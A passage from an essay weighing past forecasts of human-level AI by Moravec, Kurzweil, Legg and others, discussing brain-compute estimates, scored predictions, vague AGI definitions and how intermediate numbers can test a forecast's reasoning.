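Their brain estimate is much more open to dispute. It is at least 10,000 times Kurzweil's and a million times Moravec's. Replacing it with Kurzweil's 10^16 and leaving everything else unchanged raises the probability of a low enough running cost to 68% and the overall probability to 1.7%.

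Today's models also suggest that useful intellectual work can take far less computing than the brain estimate. A model with 100 billion parameters that produces 80 tokens a second performs about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, at least six million times less than that estimate and below the lower end of the range to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% probability. Such models fall short of doing nearly all valuable work, so they do not establish how much computing that would take. But the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year, mostly for reasons other than better chips, so a cost forecast that relies mainly on hardware progress could easily be too pessimistic.

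Even if the running cost were certain to fall far enough, the other nine probabilities would still multiply to 2.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result, but they defend theirs by saying that each assumes the earlier steps succeeded. That assumption is hard to apply consistently. An AI that needed much less computing would also need fewer chips and power plants, which would make another of their steps, which they put at 46%, considerably more likely.

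### How much the record can show

These forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because the forecasters influenced one another. Kurzweil used Moravec's historical data, and he thanks Moravec for reviewing the scientific content of his 2005 book. Legg told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his beliefs around 2001 after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s, but their agreement is little more evidence than a single forecast would be.

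A larger sample comes from the specific claims in Kurzweil's 1999 book, most of which were not about human-level AI. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports how volunteers from the online forum LessWrong scored them:

| Claims for | Number | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Many of the predictions that Kurzweil got wrong for 2009 had come true by 2020. So he was often right about the direction of technology but too optimistic about its speed, and his accuracy fell as he looked further ahead. This is a reason to doubt his later dates, but only a weak reason to doubt his dates for AI, which has recently advanced faster than many of the other things he wrote about.

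Loose definitions also make forecasts hard to score. Legg told Patel in 2023 that he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He meant a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically do, and he would accept that it had arrived once people tried hard to find exceptions and failed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now calls this minimal AGI. He expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. A critic using the full definition and a supporter using the minimal one could therefore disagree by up to six years about when the forecast came true.

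People who run AI companies also use different milestones. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are, like, in the singularity now". That January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI better than people at essentially everything was still a few years away, if the trend continued. Kurzweil's Turing test should be easier to score than these milestones because he set out detailed rules for it in 2002.

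Most of the dates forecast for AI are also still in the future. In 2011 Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a bell curve stretched toward later dates, with its peak in 2025 and its average in 2028, which puts the median at about 2027. Under that forecast, AGI had about an even chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so its absence at that point would hardly be evidence against him.

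AGI arriving in 2028 would be better evidence for Legg's forecast, but not overwhelming. His distribution gives that year a probability of about 7%, while someone in 2011 who thought AGI equally likely in every year of the next century would have given it 1%. The result would favor Legg's forecast by about seven to one, but it would not show which of his reasons were correct.

### Right dates and right models

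A forecast can get the date right with the wrong compute gap and growth rate, because a larger gap makes the date later and faster growth makes it earlier. A gap of 12 orders of magnitude closes in 12 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. A gap of 6 orders of magnitude also closes in 12 years if effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year. If AI arrived in the twelfth year, both forecasts would have the right date, but at least one would have the wrong gap and growth rate.

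Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, yet his date for a $1,000 machine with that power stayed at about 2030 or moved slightly earlier. The price of computing had been falling faster than he had assumed, which offset the higher requirement. His accuracy on hardware is an achievement, but it supports his brain estimate no more than Kurzweil's, because the price of computing isn't evidence of how much computing a brain does.

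If a computer passes Kurzweil's Turing test in 2029, his date will be right even though the price-performance of computing has fallen more than 100-fold below his curve. Developers made up for the shortfall by spending far more than $1,000 and by sharing each machine among many users. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil described reverse engineering the human brain as his specific route to intelligent software. But the language models closest to passing such a test learned mainly from text, and their designers did not copy the brain region by region.

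Legg's reasoning is closer to what happened, at least as he described it in 2023. He recalled concluding that growing supplies of computing power and data would make algorithms that could use both more valuable. He also expected that in the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which they now do. But his 2009 statement that computing power was no longer the obstacle does not fit how AI developed. The machine he mentioned, which ran at 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, would have needed almost 800 years at full speed to train Grok 4. Better algorithms might have reduced that time enormously, but the leading developers also relied on much more compute.

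Cotra's model could also be right by accident. It assumed much slower algorithmic progress than Crox did in his rerun of Davidson's model. If its compute requirement is also too high, the two errors partly cancel.

Checking forecasters' intermediate numbers can distinguish such cases long before the predicted AI date. In the example with gaps of 12 and 6 orders of magnitude, the first forecaster expects effective compute to grow 10,000-fold in four years and the second expects 100-fold. Measurements in the fourth year would show which growth rate was wrong, eight years before that date.
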